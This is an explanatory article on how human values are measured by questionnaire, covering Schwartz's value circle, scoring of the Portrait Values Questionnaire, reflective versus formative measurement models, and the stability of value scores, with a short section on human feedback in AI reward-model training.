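# The stability of measured human values, and whether answers reflect a value or make it up

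## What do value surveys ask, and what do their scores stand for?

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security, independence or the welfare of others, that a person treats as important across many situations. Social scientists measure values mostly by questionnaire, and use the scores to explain how people vote, worship and choose careers, and to compare countries. More recently, AI developers have begun to collect human judgements on a large scale to train their systems. Both groups commonly read the answers as signs of something the respondent held before being asked. Whether they are right depends partly on the questions and on how researchers turn the answers into scores.

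### Values, attitudes and preferences

Much of the research follows the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide the life of a person or group. An attitude is narrower because it is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a law or a politician. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes in this way. A preference between two options is narrower still because it only ranks one above the other, and the person may dislike both.

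Values shape attitudes and preferences, but inferring a value from an attitude is risky because several values usually bear on the same act. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while giving up some pleasure and independence. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018), the psychologist Milton Rokeach had already criticized an earlier test, the Study of Values, for measuring attitudes instead of ideals about how one ought to live. Rokeach had people rank 36 such ideals as guiding principles in their lives, and Schwartz built on that list.

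Values also belong to groups. *Values* (2015), a psychological overview, describes societies as having their own value-based norms and priorities, and notes that researchers seldom treat attitudes as belonging to groups.

Values are awkward to ask about because most people seldom ask themselves what they value. Schwartz holds that the effect of values on everyday decisions is rarely conscious, and that people become aware of their values mainly when a decision brings two they cherish into conflict.

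### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz derived his list of values from three requirements that every society must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. The original theory has ten values in four higher-order groups. The refined theory of 2012 splits several of these values and adds two new ones, for a total of nineteen.

| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal | Narrower values in the refined theory |
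|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Not divided |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Not divided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Not divided |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
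| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Not divided |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

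The two additions are humility and face, which is the wish to protect one's public image. Humility is on the border between conservation and self-transcendence, and face is on the border between self-enhancement and conservation.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both, as when someone seeks success and authority together. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one can get in the way of the other. For example, a person intent on personal success will often have less time to help others. Overall, the circle sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

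The evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places questions close together on a map if people tend to answer them alike. When Schwartz mapped the answers of 11,128 people in six countries to 21 questions, every question fell in the region of the value it was meant to measure, and the regions followed the predicted order with one small deviation. This is good evidence about how answers vary from person to person, but weaker evidence that each person has ten separate values, which the theory does not require. Schwartz called his division into ten arbitrary as early as 1992, and he and his colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours, which can be divided into few colours or many. A score for "security" is therefore a score for one stretch of the circle, whose ends a researcher has chosen.

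### From an answer to a score

In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents compare themselves with people in short descriptions that don't mention values. They hear or read each description and say how much the person is like them, on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One description is of a man who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks" and wants an exciting life; women get the same description of a woman. The European Social Survey, which has run every two years since 2002, included a 21-item version.

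Schwartz has respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because thinking about themselves first might bring to mind many traits that the portrait leaves out and so hide a similarity in values.

The German social science institute GESIS documents the scoring in three steps. The researcher first reverses the answer codes, so that 6 stands for the greatest likeness, and then averages the items for each value to get a raw score. Most values have two items, and universalism has three. Suppose a respondent gives a 4 to the adventurer and a 5 to the other stimulation portrait, of someone who likes surprises and looks for new things to do. The raw stimulation score is 4.5.

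The third step is centring, in which the researcher subtracts the respondent's mean over all 21 items from the raw score of 4.5. If that mean is 4.8, the centred score is −0.3, and stimulation matters to this person slightly less than values do on average. A second respondent with the same raw score and an overall mean of 3.7 gets +0.8. Borg and Bardi observe that researchers typically centre the ratings, or remove each person's mean by another statistical method, before analysing them. Schwartz gives two reasons. First, some people rate nearly everything as important while others keep to the middle of the scale. Second, the trade-off between values guides behaviour, so researchers should measure the values' relative importance.

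Centring treats a high overall mean as a habit of answering, although some people may really care more about everything. It also makes a respondent's 21 answers sum to zero, so one score can rise only if another falls. For some purposes, such as studying how the items group together, GESIS recommends the raw scores.

Wording also affects the level of a score, so a raw mean of 4.5 can't be interpreted without knowing how the items were worded. In the pilot study for the European Social Survey, British and Dutch respondents ranked achievement ninth of the ten values, whereas earlier European samples had ranked it between third and seventh. Schwartz suspected that one of the two achievement portraits sounded unattractive, and rewrote it. He also reserved the word "very" for portraits that nearly everyone would otherwise endorse, to spread out the answers.

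### Constructs, indicators and error

A few terms from measurement theory make it possible to say what such a score stands for. The construct is the thing that a set of questions is meant to measure, here the importance a person gives to stimulation. Each observed answer is an indicator. Nobody can observe the importance itself, so researchers treat it as a latent variable, a quantity that they infer from the indicators. In the simplest account,

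answer = importance of stimulation + random error,

where the error covers lapses of attention, a misheard word, or a coin-flip between "like me" and "somewhat like me". Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Suppose that, across a sample, real differences in importance contribute a variance of 0.9 to each answer and error contributes 0.6. One answer then has a reliability of 0.9/1.5, or 0.60. Averaging two such answers halves the error variance, provided the errors are independent, and reliability rises to 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

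Researchers cannot observe the two variances separately, so they commonly estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with the correlations between them. GESIS reports alphas for the 21-item scale from .40 for tradition to .72 for achievement, based on 54,673 people in 29 countries. These are low by the usual standards. An alpha of .40 for a pair of items means the two answers correlate at only about .25.

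Some of the shortfall in alpha comes from the range of the items rather than from noise. Schwartz chose items to cover the breadth of each value, so one tradition portrait is about modesty and the other about following customs. People can hold firm but different views on the two, which can lower alpha even when they answer carefully. This raises the question of what a single tradition score measures.

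Other influences on an answer are systematic, so averaging more answers of the same kind would not remove them. The team coordinating the European Social Survey raised this problem in an exchange printed with Schwartz's proposal. They argued that liking to take risks may follow from valuing an exciting life, but it also depends on how averse to risk a person is, and someone could value excitement and still dislike danger. To test this, the team split three portraits into two halves, one about importance and one about feelings or wishes, and asked respondents about both. In the Dutch data, the halves correlated at .85, .91 and .95 after correction for random error. A formal test rejected a perfect correlation for all three, but the team judged the halves to be the same for practical purposes. That seems fair for these items, though the team tested only three.

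Everyone in the exchange assumed that the value comes first and produces the answers. Measurement theorists call this a reflective model, as opposed to a formative model, in which the answers together form the value.

### Other questionnaires, other assumptions

The older Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) is more direct. Respondents read 57 abstract terms, such as social justice or wealth, each with a short gloss, and rate each as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick their most and least important values as anchors. The PVQ replaced the abstract terms with portraits and comes in several lengths. Besides the 21-item version, there is a 40-item version, whose items are also mostly two sentences long, and a revised version, the PVQ-RR, with 57 single-sentence items that give scores for all nineteen values.

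In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) writes that the SVS assumes people have consciously articulated values and can report them, while the PVQ assumes only that they can recognise their values when they compare themselves with someone else. In an earlier defence of the portraits, he wrote that few people spend time thinking about what matters to them, and that some of those who face a direct question "really don't have clear answers". These people may have no definite values to report, or they may have values that are hard to reach by introspection, as the portrait format assumes.

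Some evidence suggests that the two questionnaires measure the same values. Among Israeli students who completed both, scores for the same value correlated between .44 (conformity) and .70 (stimulation), always more strongly than scores for different values. Random error in short scales lowers these correlations, and adding items reduces its effect. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .57 for the ten values in the 21-item version and .77 for the same ten in the 57-item PVQ-RR.

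The European Social Survey has since changed its questions. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, describe a gender-neutral scale for the round that began in 2025. It has 20 items, nearly all of them a single statement. They tested it in interviews with 21 people in Germany, some of them refugees from Ukraine. Several participants said that the war and their displacement had changed them, and asked whether they should answer as they were before the war or as they are today. The researchers added "now" to the instructions.

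The other main tradition is the World Values Survey, which grew out of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's work and has covered more than a hundred countries since 1981. Its interviewers ask mostly about concrete matters such as religion, politics, work and family, and researchers combine the answers into broad dimensions. One is Inglehart's scale, which runs from materialism (putting physical and economic security first) to postmaterialism (putting freedom and self-expression first). A later one is the index of emancipative values.

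Schwartz objects that answers to concrete questions reflect passing conditions. On Inglehart's short scale, people choose among goals for their country, including fighting rising prices. In a 1999 experiment that Schwartz cites, Clarke and colleagues replaced that goal with creating more jobs. The new wording produced more "materialists" when unemployment was high, and the old wording produced more when inflation was high. But Schwartz was promoting a rival measure. Hanel and colleagues cite a study in which Inglehart's measure predicted outcomes such as church attendance and openness to immigration more consistently than Schwartz's, despite its lower internal consistency.

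### Human feedback in AI training

Training an AI model on human feedback also turns people's answers into scores. Typically, a language model writes two replies to the same request, and annotators mark the better one. Some developers also collect ratings of single replies. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that the one annotators chose usually scores higher. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well. Annotators judge only a small sample of replies, and the reward model's scores replace their judgments on the rest.

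Each choice is a preference between two particular texts, but the developer wants good behaviour on requests that no annotator has seen, and so assumes the choices reflect something broader. If an annotator has a settled view of what makes a reply good, careless clicks are random errors that average out over more choices. But an annotator may instead form a view while reading, based on whatever the instructions or the order and length of the replies make salient. More choices under the same conditions will then reproduce those influences, and training will build them into the model.

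## What is the difference between answers that reflect a trait and answers that make it up?

When researchers average several answers into one score, they usually assume that a single trait influences all of them. But a doctor who asks how much beer, wine and spirits a patient drinks in a week adds the amounts just to get the total alcohol intake, and needn't assume that anything in the patient makes the three amounts rise and fall together. Measurement theorists call the first model reflective and the second formative. The two models require different questions, checks and interpretations of the score.

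### Two equations

In a reflective model, the construct causes the answers:

x_j = λ_j η + ε_j

Here x_j is a person's answer to question j, and η (eta) is the latent variable, such as the importance the person gives to stimulation. The loading λ_j (lambda) is the strength of the latent variable's effect on that answer. The error ε_j (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, Edwards (2011) includes both random error and whatever is specific to the question in this term. Under this model, a person who comes to care more about excitement should rate both stimulation portraits as more like them.

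In a formative model, the arrow runs the other way:

η = γ_1x_1 + γ_2x_2 + … + γ_nx_n + ζ

The weight γ_j (gamma) is the contribution of indicator j, and the disturbance ζ (zeta) covers everything else that contributes to the construct. The individual answers have no error terms, so the model treats each of them as accurate.

In the doctor's case, the weights are the strengths of the drinks. A litre of beer at 5 per cent contains 50 millilitres of pure alcohol, and a 750-millilitre bottle of wine at 12 per cent contains 90. Someone who drinks two litres of beer and one bottle of wine in a week takes in 190 millilitres. If they also drink cider and the doctor hasn't asked about it, the alcohol in the cider is part of ζ. If they replace some of the beer with wine, one answer goes down and the other goes up, but the total may not change. In a reflective model with positive loadings, a change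 in the construct moves all the answers in the same direction, so opposite movements can only come from error.

### Causes and components

In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) separate two relations that are both called "formative". In one, the indicators cause the latent variable, and Bollen and Bauldry call them causal indicators. For example, changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house all add to a person's exposure to stress. So do many events that a questionnaire leaves out, which is why the equation needs a disturbance term. Each weight is the effect of one more unit of x_j on the latent variable when the other indicators stay the same, and a researcher can be wrong about its size.

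The other relation is that of parts to a whole. A composite is an exact weighted sum,

C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n

and it has no disturbance because the researcher has defined it as that sum. Coltman, Devinney and colleagues (2008), in *Formative versus reflective measurement models*, give the example of the Human Development Index, which combines a country's health, education and income. A statistician who changed the weights would produce a different index without discovering anything about the countries. The 2013 article *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat", and compares them to professional accreditation, where an authority decrees what counts.

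Causal indicators also have to fit the definition of the construct. A cause outside that definition is only a control variable. Age, for instance, may affect how healthy people feel, but it isn't part of what "perceived health" means. A composite, by contrast, can combine almost anything. Bollen and Bauldry mention a researcher who combines age, sex and race just to compare their joint effect with that of education.

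Total alcohol intake is a composite, because the wine someone drinks is part of the total rather than a cause of it. Intoxication, by contrast, is a state of the drinker that also depends on body weight and whether they have eaten recently. The amounts someone drinks help cause intoxication, though critics of formative models would deny that those amounts measure it.

### A pattern in the correlations

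Suppose four questions reflect one latent variable, with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5. Suppose also that a researcher has standardized the answers and the latent variable to a variance of 1, and that the errors are independent of the latent variable and of one another. Two answers can then correlate only because of the latent variable, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For questions 1 and 2 it is .8 × .7, or .56. There are three ways to split the four questions into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same result each time:

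| Pairs of questions | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | .56 × .30 | .168 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | .48 × .35 | .168 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | .40 × .42 | .168 |

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. This is true whatever the loadings are, so a researcher can check the pattern without knowing them. The difference between two of these products is called a tetrad. In a reflective model with independent errors, every tetrad is zero apart from sampling error, and statisticians call these vanishing tetrads. The idea goes back to Spearman and Holzinger in 1924, and in 2000 Bollen and Ting turned it into a test for choosing between measurement models.

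A formative model makes no such prediction, because it takes the correlations among the indicators as given. Suppose that in one town beer correlates −.20 with wine and .30 with spirits, while cider correlates .25 with wine and .10 with spirits. The product of the beer–wine and spirits–cider correlations is −.02, while the product of the beer–spirits and wine–cider correlations is .075. We can still add up the alcohol from the four drinks even though these products differ.

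Coltman and colleagues applied the test to answers from 163 managers of multinational firms' subsidiaries in 35 countries. The questions covered five kinds of pressure on an international business: government influence, local infrastructure, global competition, technological change and the sharing of resources. The test rejected the reflective model for the first four (p < .01 each time) but not for resource sharing (p = .59). A tetrad needs four questions and the resource-sharing scale had only three, so the team added an unrelated fourth. Most values in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire have only two portraits, which give a single correlation, so the test can't be run within one of those values.

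Even with enough questions, the test can't settle by itself whether indicators are reflective or formative. Coltman and colleagues point out that tetrads can fail to vanish because the indicators are formative or because the errors in a sound reflective scale are correlated. Similar wording can correlate the errors, as can a habit of rating everything highly, which researchers already suspect in value surveys. A failed test therefore counts against a single latent variable with independent errors, but it doesn't show which model should replace it. Edwards adds that formative indicators may show the reflective pattern by accident.

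Edwards also criticizes researchers who conclude from a low Cronbach's alpha that their questions must be formative, because the questions may simply be poor. The low alpha for tradition in the European Social Survey is therefore compatible with the tradition score being a sum of unrelated parts, but doesn't show that it is.

### Leaving out a question

The difference matters most when a researcher shortens a questionnaire. In the reflective example, the sum of all four answers has a reliability of .75. Dropping the weakest question, whose loading is .5, lowers reliability to .74, and dropping the strongest instead lowers it to .63. In both cases the researcher still measures the same latent variable, but less precisely, and could restore the lost precision by adding another question on the same theme.

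Suppose Anna drinks 10 units of alcohol a week from beer and 2 from wine, while Ben drinks 1 from beer and 14 from wine. Ben drinks more in total, by 15 units to 12. If the doctor drops the question about wine, Anna appears to drink more, by 10 units to 1. More questions about beer will not correct this, since the score now measures only beer drinking. As the psychometricians Bollen and Lennox wrote, "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct" (quoted in Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008, *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*).

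Bollen and Lennox concluded that a formative measure must include all of its indicators. According to Coltman and colleagues, the marketing scholar John Rossiter thought this too strict, and held that indicators are adequate for prediction if they represent the domain of interest. That may be true when the missing parts are small. But leaving out a causal indicator can also bias the estimated weights of any others that correlate with it.

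### Choosing between the models

In 2003 Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff published a set of decision rules that much of the later literature follows. Coltman and colleagues built on them, and kept the same four considerations at the centre:

| Question | Reflective model | Formative model |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does causation run? | A change in the construct changes the answers | A change in an indicator changes the construct |
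| Are the indicators interchangeable? | Yes, since they share a theme | No, since each may cover a different part |
| Do the indicators rise and fall together? | Yes | They may or may not |
| Do they share causes and effects? | Yes | Not necessarily |

The direction of causation is the most basic of the four, and researchers usually settle it with a thought experiment. Bollen and Bauldry do this for five health questions that 483 Americans answered in the 1991 General Social Survey. If people come to feel healthier, they should rate their health higher and say they're more satisfied with it, so those two answers are effects. The other three questions asked whether the person had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, had been in hospital or disabled in that year, or had been in hospital or disabled in the four years before it. These answers are better treated as causes, because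 a hospital stay can make people feel less healthy, but feeling less healthy won't necessarily put them in hospital and can't change what happened three years ago.

The same exercise gives a less clear result for values. If a person comes to care more about excitement, we would expect both stimulation answers to rise. But a person could come to identify more with tradition's portrait of modesty without caring more about custom. The two tradition answers may therefore reflect two different things, which the researcher adds together. The score would then be reflective at the level of the single answer and formative at the level of the total. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) describes mixed structures of this kind and recommends justifying the direction of the relation separately at each level. Schwartz and his colleagues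 later made humility a separate value, so they evidently saw a case for splitting tradition too.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the data should have in this choice. Coltman and colleagues report that the psychologist Denny Borsboom and Rossiter wanted researchers to decide on theory alone, while others wanted empirical checks as well. When Coltman's team used the five pressures to predict how much autonomy a subsidiary has, the formative version explained 23 per cent of the variance and the reflective version 17 per cent. But they acknowledge that a formative model always explains more, because its weights are chosen to predict the outcome. Kruasom notes more generally that models with different causal structures can fit the same correlations equally well. Evidence about timing, or an experiment that changes one indicator, is more useful for choosing between the models than a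 better fit.

### Why a formative model needs outcomes

Someone who adds up alcohol knows the weights beforehand. A researcher cannot estimate the weights from data with this equation alone, because nobody observes η and nothing else in the equation depends on it. Any weights, and any amount of disturbance, would fit the answers equally well. Statisticians call such a model "not identified".

The remedy is to add outcomes, meaning observed variables that the construct affects. For each outcome y_k, let

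y_k = β_k η + e_k

where β_k (beta) is the effect of the construct on that outcome and e_k is the outcome's own error. Putting the formative equation in place of η gives

y_k = β_k(γ_1x_1 + γ_2x_2 + … + γ_nx_n) + β_kζ + e_k

A regression of y_1 on the indicators then estimates the products β_1γ_1, β_1γ_2 and so on, which show the relative sizes of the weights. With only one outcome, the researcher can't separate ζ from e_1. With two outcomes, ζ contributes to both, while the errors e_1 and e_2 are separate, so any correlation between the outcomes that the indicators don't explain must come from ζ. The researcher can use this correlation to estimate the size of ζ after fixing a unit for η. In the health example, the two answers about feeling healthy can serve as the outcomes. A model with causes on one side and effects on the other is called MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes".

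With the outcomes in place, the formative model does make a testable prediction. Each indicator affects the outcomes only through the construct, so it must affect them in the same ratio, β_1 to β_2. If intoxication impairs balance twice as much as it impairs memory, then beer, wine and spirits must each do the same. Franke and colleagues show that a model can break this rule and still appear to fit well. They reanalysed a study of companies that used legal, economic and philanthropic conduct as indicators of "corporate citizenship", and customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment as outcomes. All three weights were significant and one common index of fit was .98, but economic conduct affected the outcomes in a different ratio from legal conduct. When the team let economic conduct affect the outcomes directly, the chi-square measure of misfit fell from 15.62 to 3.36, with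 two fewer degrees of freedom, and one of the three effects of economic conduct was not significant.

### What the wrong model does

Many researchers fit a reflective model out of habit. Coltman and colleagues looked through the 2006 papers in two business journals and found that researchers had treated nearly 95 per cent of the constructs measured with several questions as reflective, without considering an alternative.

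Jarvis and colleagues used simulations to study the consequences of misspecification. They generated data from one model, fit a different one and compared the estimates with the true values. They warned of "very serious consequences for the theoretical conclusions" if even one formative construct in a larger model was misspecified. *Design Effects on Findings in Simulations Comparing Formative and Reflective Measurement Specifications* describes a challenge by Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas, who extended the simulations in 2012. They compared standardized coefficients and argued that earlier work had paid too little attention to the units of the latent variables. A latent variable has no natural unit, so its raw coefficient depends partly on the unit the researcher chooses, and two models can have different raw coefficients while describing nearly the same relation. Large errors in raw coefficients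 are therefore weaker evidence of harm than they look.

Treating formative questions as reflective can also change what a scale measures. Scale developers usually delete questions that correlate poorly with the rest, which is sensible for reflective questions but removes part of the subject for formative ones. For example, a doctor who pruned an alcohol questionnaire this way might be left with only the questions about beer and cider, because the same people happen to drink both. When Coltman and colleagues pruned a broad reflective scale of pressures towards global integration, only the questions about global competition remained. The scale kept its name but no longer covered pressures from technology and shared resources. Kruasom calls this "construct drift" when it happens gradually.

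### Does the construct's meaning change with the outcome?

A formative model avoids that mistake, but if a researcher estimates its weights from outcomes, different outcomes may give different weights, and the construct may change meaning under the same name. Franke and colleagues use the drinks example again to explain this. When the outcomes are symptoms of intoxication, beer, wine and spirits are indicators of alcohol consumption. When the outcome is fullness, they become indicators of the liquid or calories a person has taken in, and beer gets a larger weight.

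The team found similar shifts in data on 331 films. They treated the drawing power of a film's stars, director and producer as indicators of how attractive its personnel were. When the outcomes were the number of cinema screens in the first two weeks, the weights were .20 for the stars and .12 for the director, while the producer's .10 was not significant. When the outcomes were box-office takings, the weights were .14 for the stars, .20 for the director and .15 for the producer. When the outcomes were the ratings of critics and viewers, only the director's weight was significant. A model with all eight outcomes fitted very badly.

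In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) used an older term, interpretational confounding, for cases where a construct's meaning in the data differs from the meaning the researcher gave it. They judged formative models especially prone to this and advised researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible. Edwards agrees and quotes the sociologist David Heise, who wrote in 1972 that an estimated formative construct is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis". Researchers therefore can't reuse the weights from one study in another as if they formed a general scale.

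The sociologist Kenneth Bollen replied in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator* (2007) that the problem comes from a misspecified model, not from whether the indicators cause the latent variable or reflect it. If three indicators really do cause one latent variable, their weights will be the same whichever outcomes the researcher uses, apart from sampling error and the choice of unit. Weights that shift beyond that are a sign that the model is wrong. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) added, in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, that the same confounding can also occur with reflective indicators, so it is no reason to single out formative ones.

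Howell and colleagues answered, in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, that researchers will typically be unable to detect this kind of misspecification in practice or distinguish it from confounding. That seems too pessimistic when a study has many outcomes, since Franke and colleagues did detect it. But two closely related outcomes are an easy test for the model. In the film data, it passed with each of three pairs of near-duplicate outcomes but failed with the full set.

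Bollen and Bauldry attribute part of the dispute to the two meanings of "formative", which can describe either the parts of a composite or the causal indicators of a latent variable. Researchers can choose a composite's weights to suit the outcome, but the weights of causal indicators should not change with the outcome. On this account, "attractive personnel" is either a convenient summary with different weights for each purpose, or a latent variable that doesn't exist in the form the model supposes. The objection doesn't apply to a composite whose weights are fixed in advance. A patient's total of 190 millilitres of alcohol, for example, is the same whether the doctor is assessing liver risk or fitness to drive.

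### Do formative indicators measure anything?

Edwards has a more basic objection. A measure is a score, such as the figure a person writes down when asked about their income. That figure may be wrong because of poor memory, a coding mistake or a wish for privacy. Income can raise a person's social standing, but the figure has no effect once the researcher has recorded it, so a causal arrow to the construct shouldn't start from the measure. Edwards also argues that it is a mistake to treat the components of a construct as its causes, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a part isn't distinct from the whole it belongs to.

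Edwards also objects to adding unlike things together. Survey designers avoid asking for one rating of a worker's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody can tell which of the three the rating refers to. Asking about each separately and then merging the answers into one score brings back the same ambiguity. The component that varies most also has the most influence on the score. This is a serious problem for job performance, where there is no set rule for how much helpfulness makes up for a missed task. It matters much less for alcohol, because different drinks can all be measured in millilitres of pure alcohol.

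Bollen and Diamantopoulos reply that constructs exist independently of their measures in either model, and that researchers have to use theory to determine whether an indicator affects the construct or depends on it. The reply works for perceived health, because a person feels more or less healthy whether or not anyone asks about hospital stays, and those stays plausibly change the feeling. It doesn't work for the Human Development Index or total alcohol intake, because neither exists apart from its components, so the components have nothing to affect.

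Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) take a third position in their commentary *Calling models with causal indicators "measurement models" implies more than they can deliver*. They accept that indicators often cause the construct, and think psychologists are too quick to assume the reverse. But causal indicators alone can't identify which latent variable they affect. Divorce and unemployment may lead to stress, but they may also lead to poverty or loneliness. Researchers need an effect, such as feeling tense, to identify which of these the model is about. Rhemtulla and colleagues would therefore keep causal indicators in the model but stop calling that part of it measurement.

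Edwards proposes measuring each component reflectively first. A researcher who wants to study job satisfaction would ask several questions about pay, several about colleagues and so on, estimate a latent variable for each, and model overall satisfaction as an effect of those variables. Questions such as "In general, I am satisfied with my job" would measure overall satisfaction directly. If a construct is no more than its components, Edwards would drop it and study the components together. This approach accounts for error in the answers, but it requires a long questionnaire, and users sometimes need a total.

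*The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* reported in 2018 that most authors had come to reject formative measurement, and named Bollen and Diamantopoulos among the few exceptions. In September 2026, Kruasom still described the disagreement as unresolved, and suggested asking whether the construct exists beyond the chosen indicators. If it doesn't, the researcher should present the score as an index. The same question applies to nations' value scores and to people's ratings of AI outputs.

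### Answers that influence one another

The reflective and formative models both place a single construct at one end of every arrow. A network model has no such construct, and the indicators affect one another directly:

x_j = b_j1x_1 + b_j2x_2 + … + e_j

where the sum runs over the other indicators and b_jk is the effect of indicator k on indicator j. Poor sleep makes people tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and the resulting mistakes at work keep them awake. These problems tend to occur together, yet no hidden condition has to produce them all. Something similar could happen with values. Someone who takes up climbing for the adventure may learn to enjoy surprises, and a taste for surprises may lead to further adventures. "Stimulation" would then be a name for tastes that support each other.

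Such a network can produce exactly the correlations that a reflective model predicts. Suppose that four answers all influence one another equally and are otherwise alike. By symmetry, all six correlations are the same, say .36. The product of any two is .1296, so every tetrad difference is zero, just as it would be if each answer had a loading of .6 on one latent variable. Other networks can produce correlations that do not fit the reflective model. If the influence runs in a chain from answer 1 to answer 4, with a correlation of .6 at each step, answers two steps apart correlate at .36. Then r12·r34 is .36 while r13·r24 is .1296, and a large enough sample would rule out the reflective model.

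Kruasom lists networks among the structures that can resemble a common factor, alongside shared errors caused by how the questions are asked. So even if a reflective model fits a value survey, that is weak evidence that each value exists as a separate cause. An intervention would provide better evidence. If a researcher could change a person's taste for risk and nothing else, a network model would predict that the linked tastes change too, while a reflective model would predict no such change because it assumes the answers don't affect each other.

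### When data violate both models

In *Causal inference and constructed measures* (2020), the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele argues that researchers seldom test the most important assumption in either model. He separates the basic versions of the models from what he calls the structural versions. A basic reflective model describes only how the latent variable relates to its indicators. A structural one adds that only the latent variable, not any indicator, affects later outcomes such as illness. In a structural formative model, the indicators affect outcomes only through the construct. Researchers need the structural version to claim that life satisfaction lengthens life, but their usual checks, such as factor analysis, concern the basic one.

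In lecture slides, VanderWeele (2024) gives two conditions for a structural factor: the indicators have no effects of their own on anything later, and earlier events affect them only through the latent variable. These conditions are testable. If an outcome Y has no connection with the answers except through η, then

Cov(x_j, Y) = λ_j Cov(η, Y)

where Cov stands for covariance, the unstandardized form of a correlation. An answer with a loading of .8 must be 1.6 times as strongly related to mortality as an answer with a loading of .5. If one answer in the scale predicts mortality, all of them must.

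VanderWeele reports that the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used set of five statements, fails this test. Four of the statements predict death from any cause, but "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" does not. A factor model may describe the correlations among the five answers well enough, but a single underlying "satisfaction" can't explain how they relate to mortality.

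His other case is an index of social integration, which adds scores of 0 to 3 for marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. Chang and colleagues followed 76,362 American nurses from 1992 to 2014 and found that the quarter with the highest scores developed heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of the quarter with the lowest. When they examined the components separately, nurses who went to services more than once a week had 0.82 times the rate of the comparison group, and the figures for the other components were close to 1. In a structural formative model, any indicator that contributes to the construct must also affect the outcome. So either friendship is not part of social integration, or the index has no single effect on heart disease.

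The nurses chose whether to go to services, and those who went often may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, so we can't conclude from the figures that attendance protects the heart. A result near 1 also doesn't rule out a small effect of friendship. VanderWeele's argument requires only that the components relate differently to the outcome. Studies of suicide and of death from any cause found similar differences. Attendance at services had the strongest association, although marriage was also related to lower mortality.

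VanderWeele still considers the average of the five life-satisfaction statements a reasonable outcome for a study if people care equally about each one. Treating a score as a cause requires more care, and VanderWeele interprets its estimated effect through an imaginary experiment. Among similar people, researchers would assign one group at random to the mixture of circumstances found in people who score 7, and another to the mixture found in people who score 6. The estimate is the difference in outcome between the two groups, provided the study has dealt with other differences between people. It averages over the many ways of reaching each score. One person may score 6 because of a marriage and close friends, another because of a church and a choir, and the estimate doesn't imply that they have the same risk of heart disease.

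## How stable are people's answers to value surveys over time?

If a value score reflects something a person holds, the person should get a similar score a few weeks later. After several years, the score may differ because the person has changed. Researchers have tested both expectations by giving the same people value questionnaires more than once. The answers are fairly stable, though any single score contains a good deal of short-lived variation.

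### Three kinds of stability

Suppose three neighbours score 3, 4 and 5 on how much they value security, and after a series of burglaries they score 4, 5 and 6. Their rank-order stability is perfect because their order is the same, but their average has risen by a point, which researchers call a mean-level change. If instead the first neighbour had gone from 3 to 5 and the third from 5 to 3, while the second stayed at 4, the order would have reversed but the average would not have changed.

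Researchers usually measure rank-order stability with a test-retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. They measure profile stability separately for each person, to see whether what mattered most to that person still does. To do this, they correlate the person's scores for ten values on the first occasion with their scores for the same ten values on the second.

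Two value profiles can correlate highly just because most people order their values in much the same way. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) surveyed adolescents for *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, and the centred scores averaged .64 for benevolence and −1.03 for power. Any two of those adolescents would usually agree that benevolence matters more than power. Researchers therefore also calculate distinctive profile stability, by first subtracting the sample's average profile from each person's scores.

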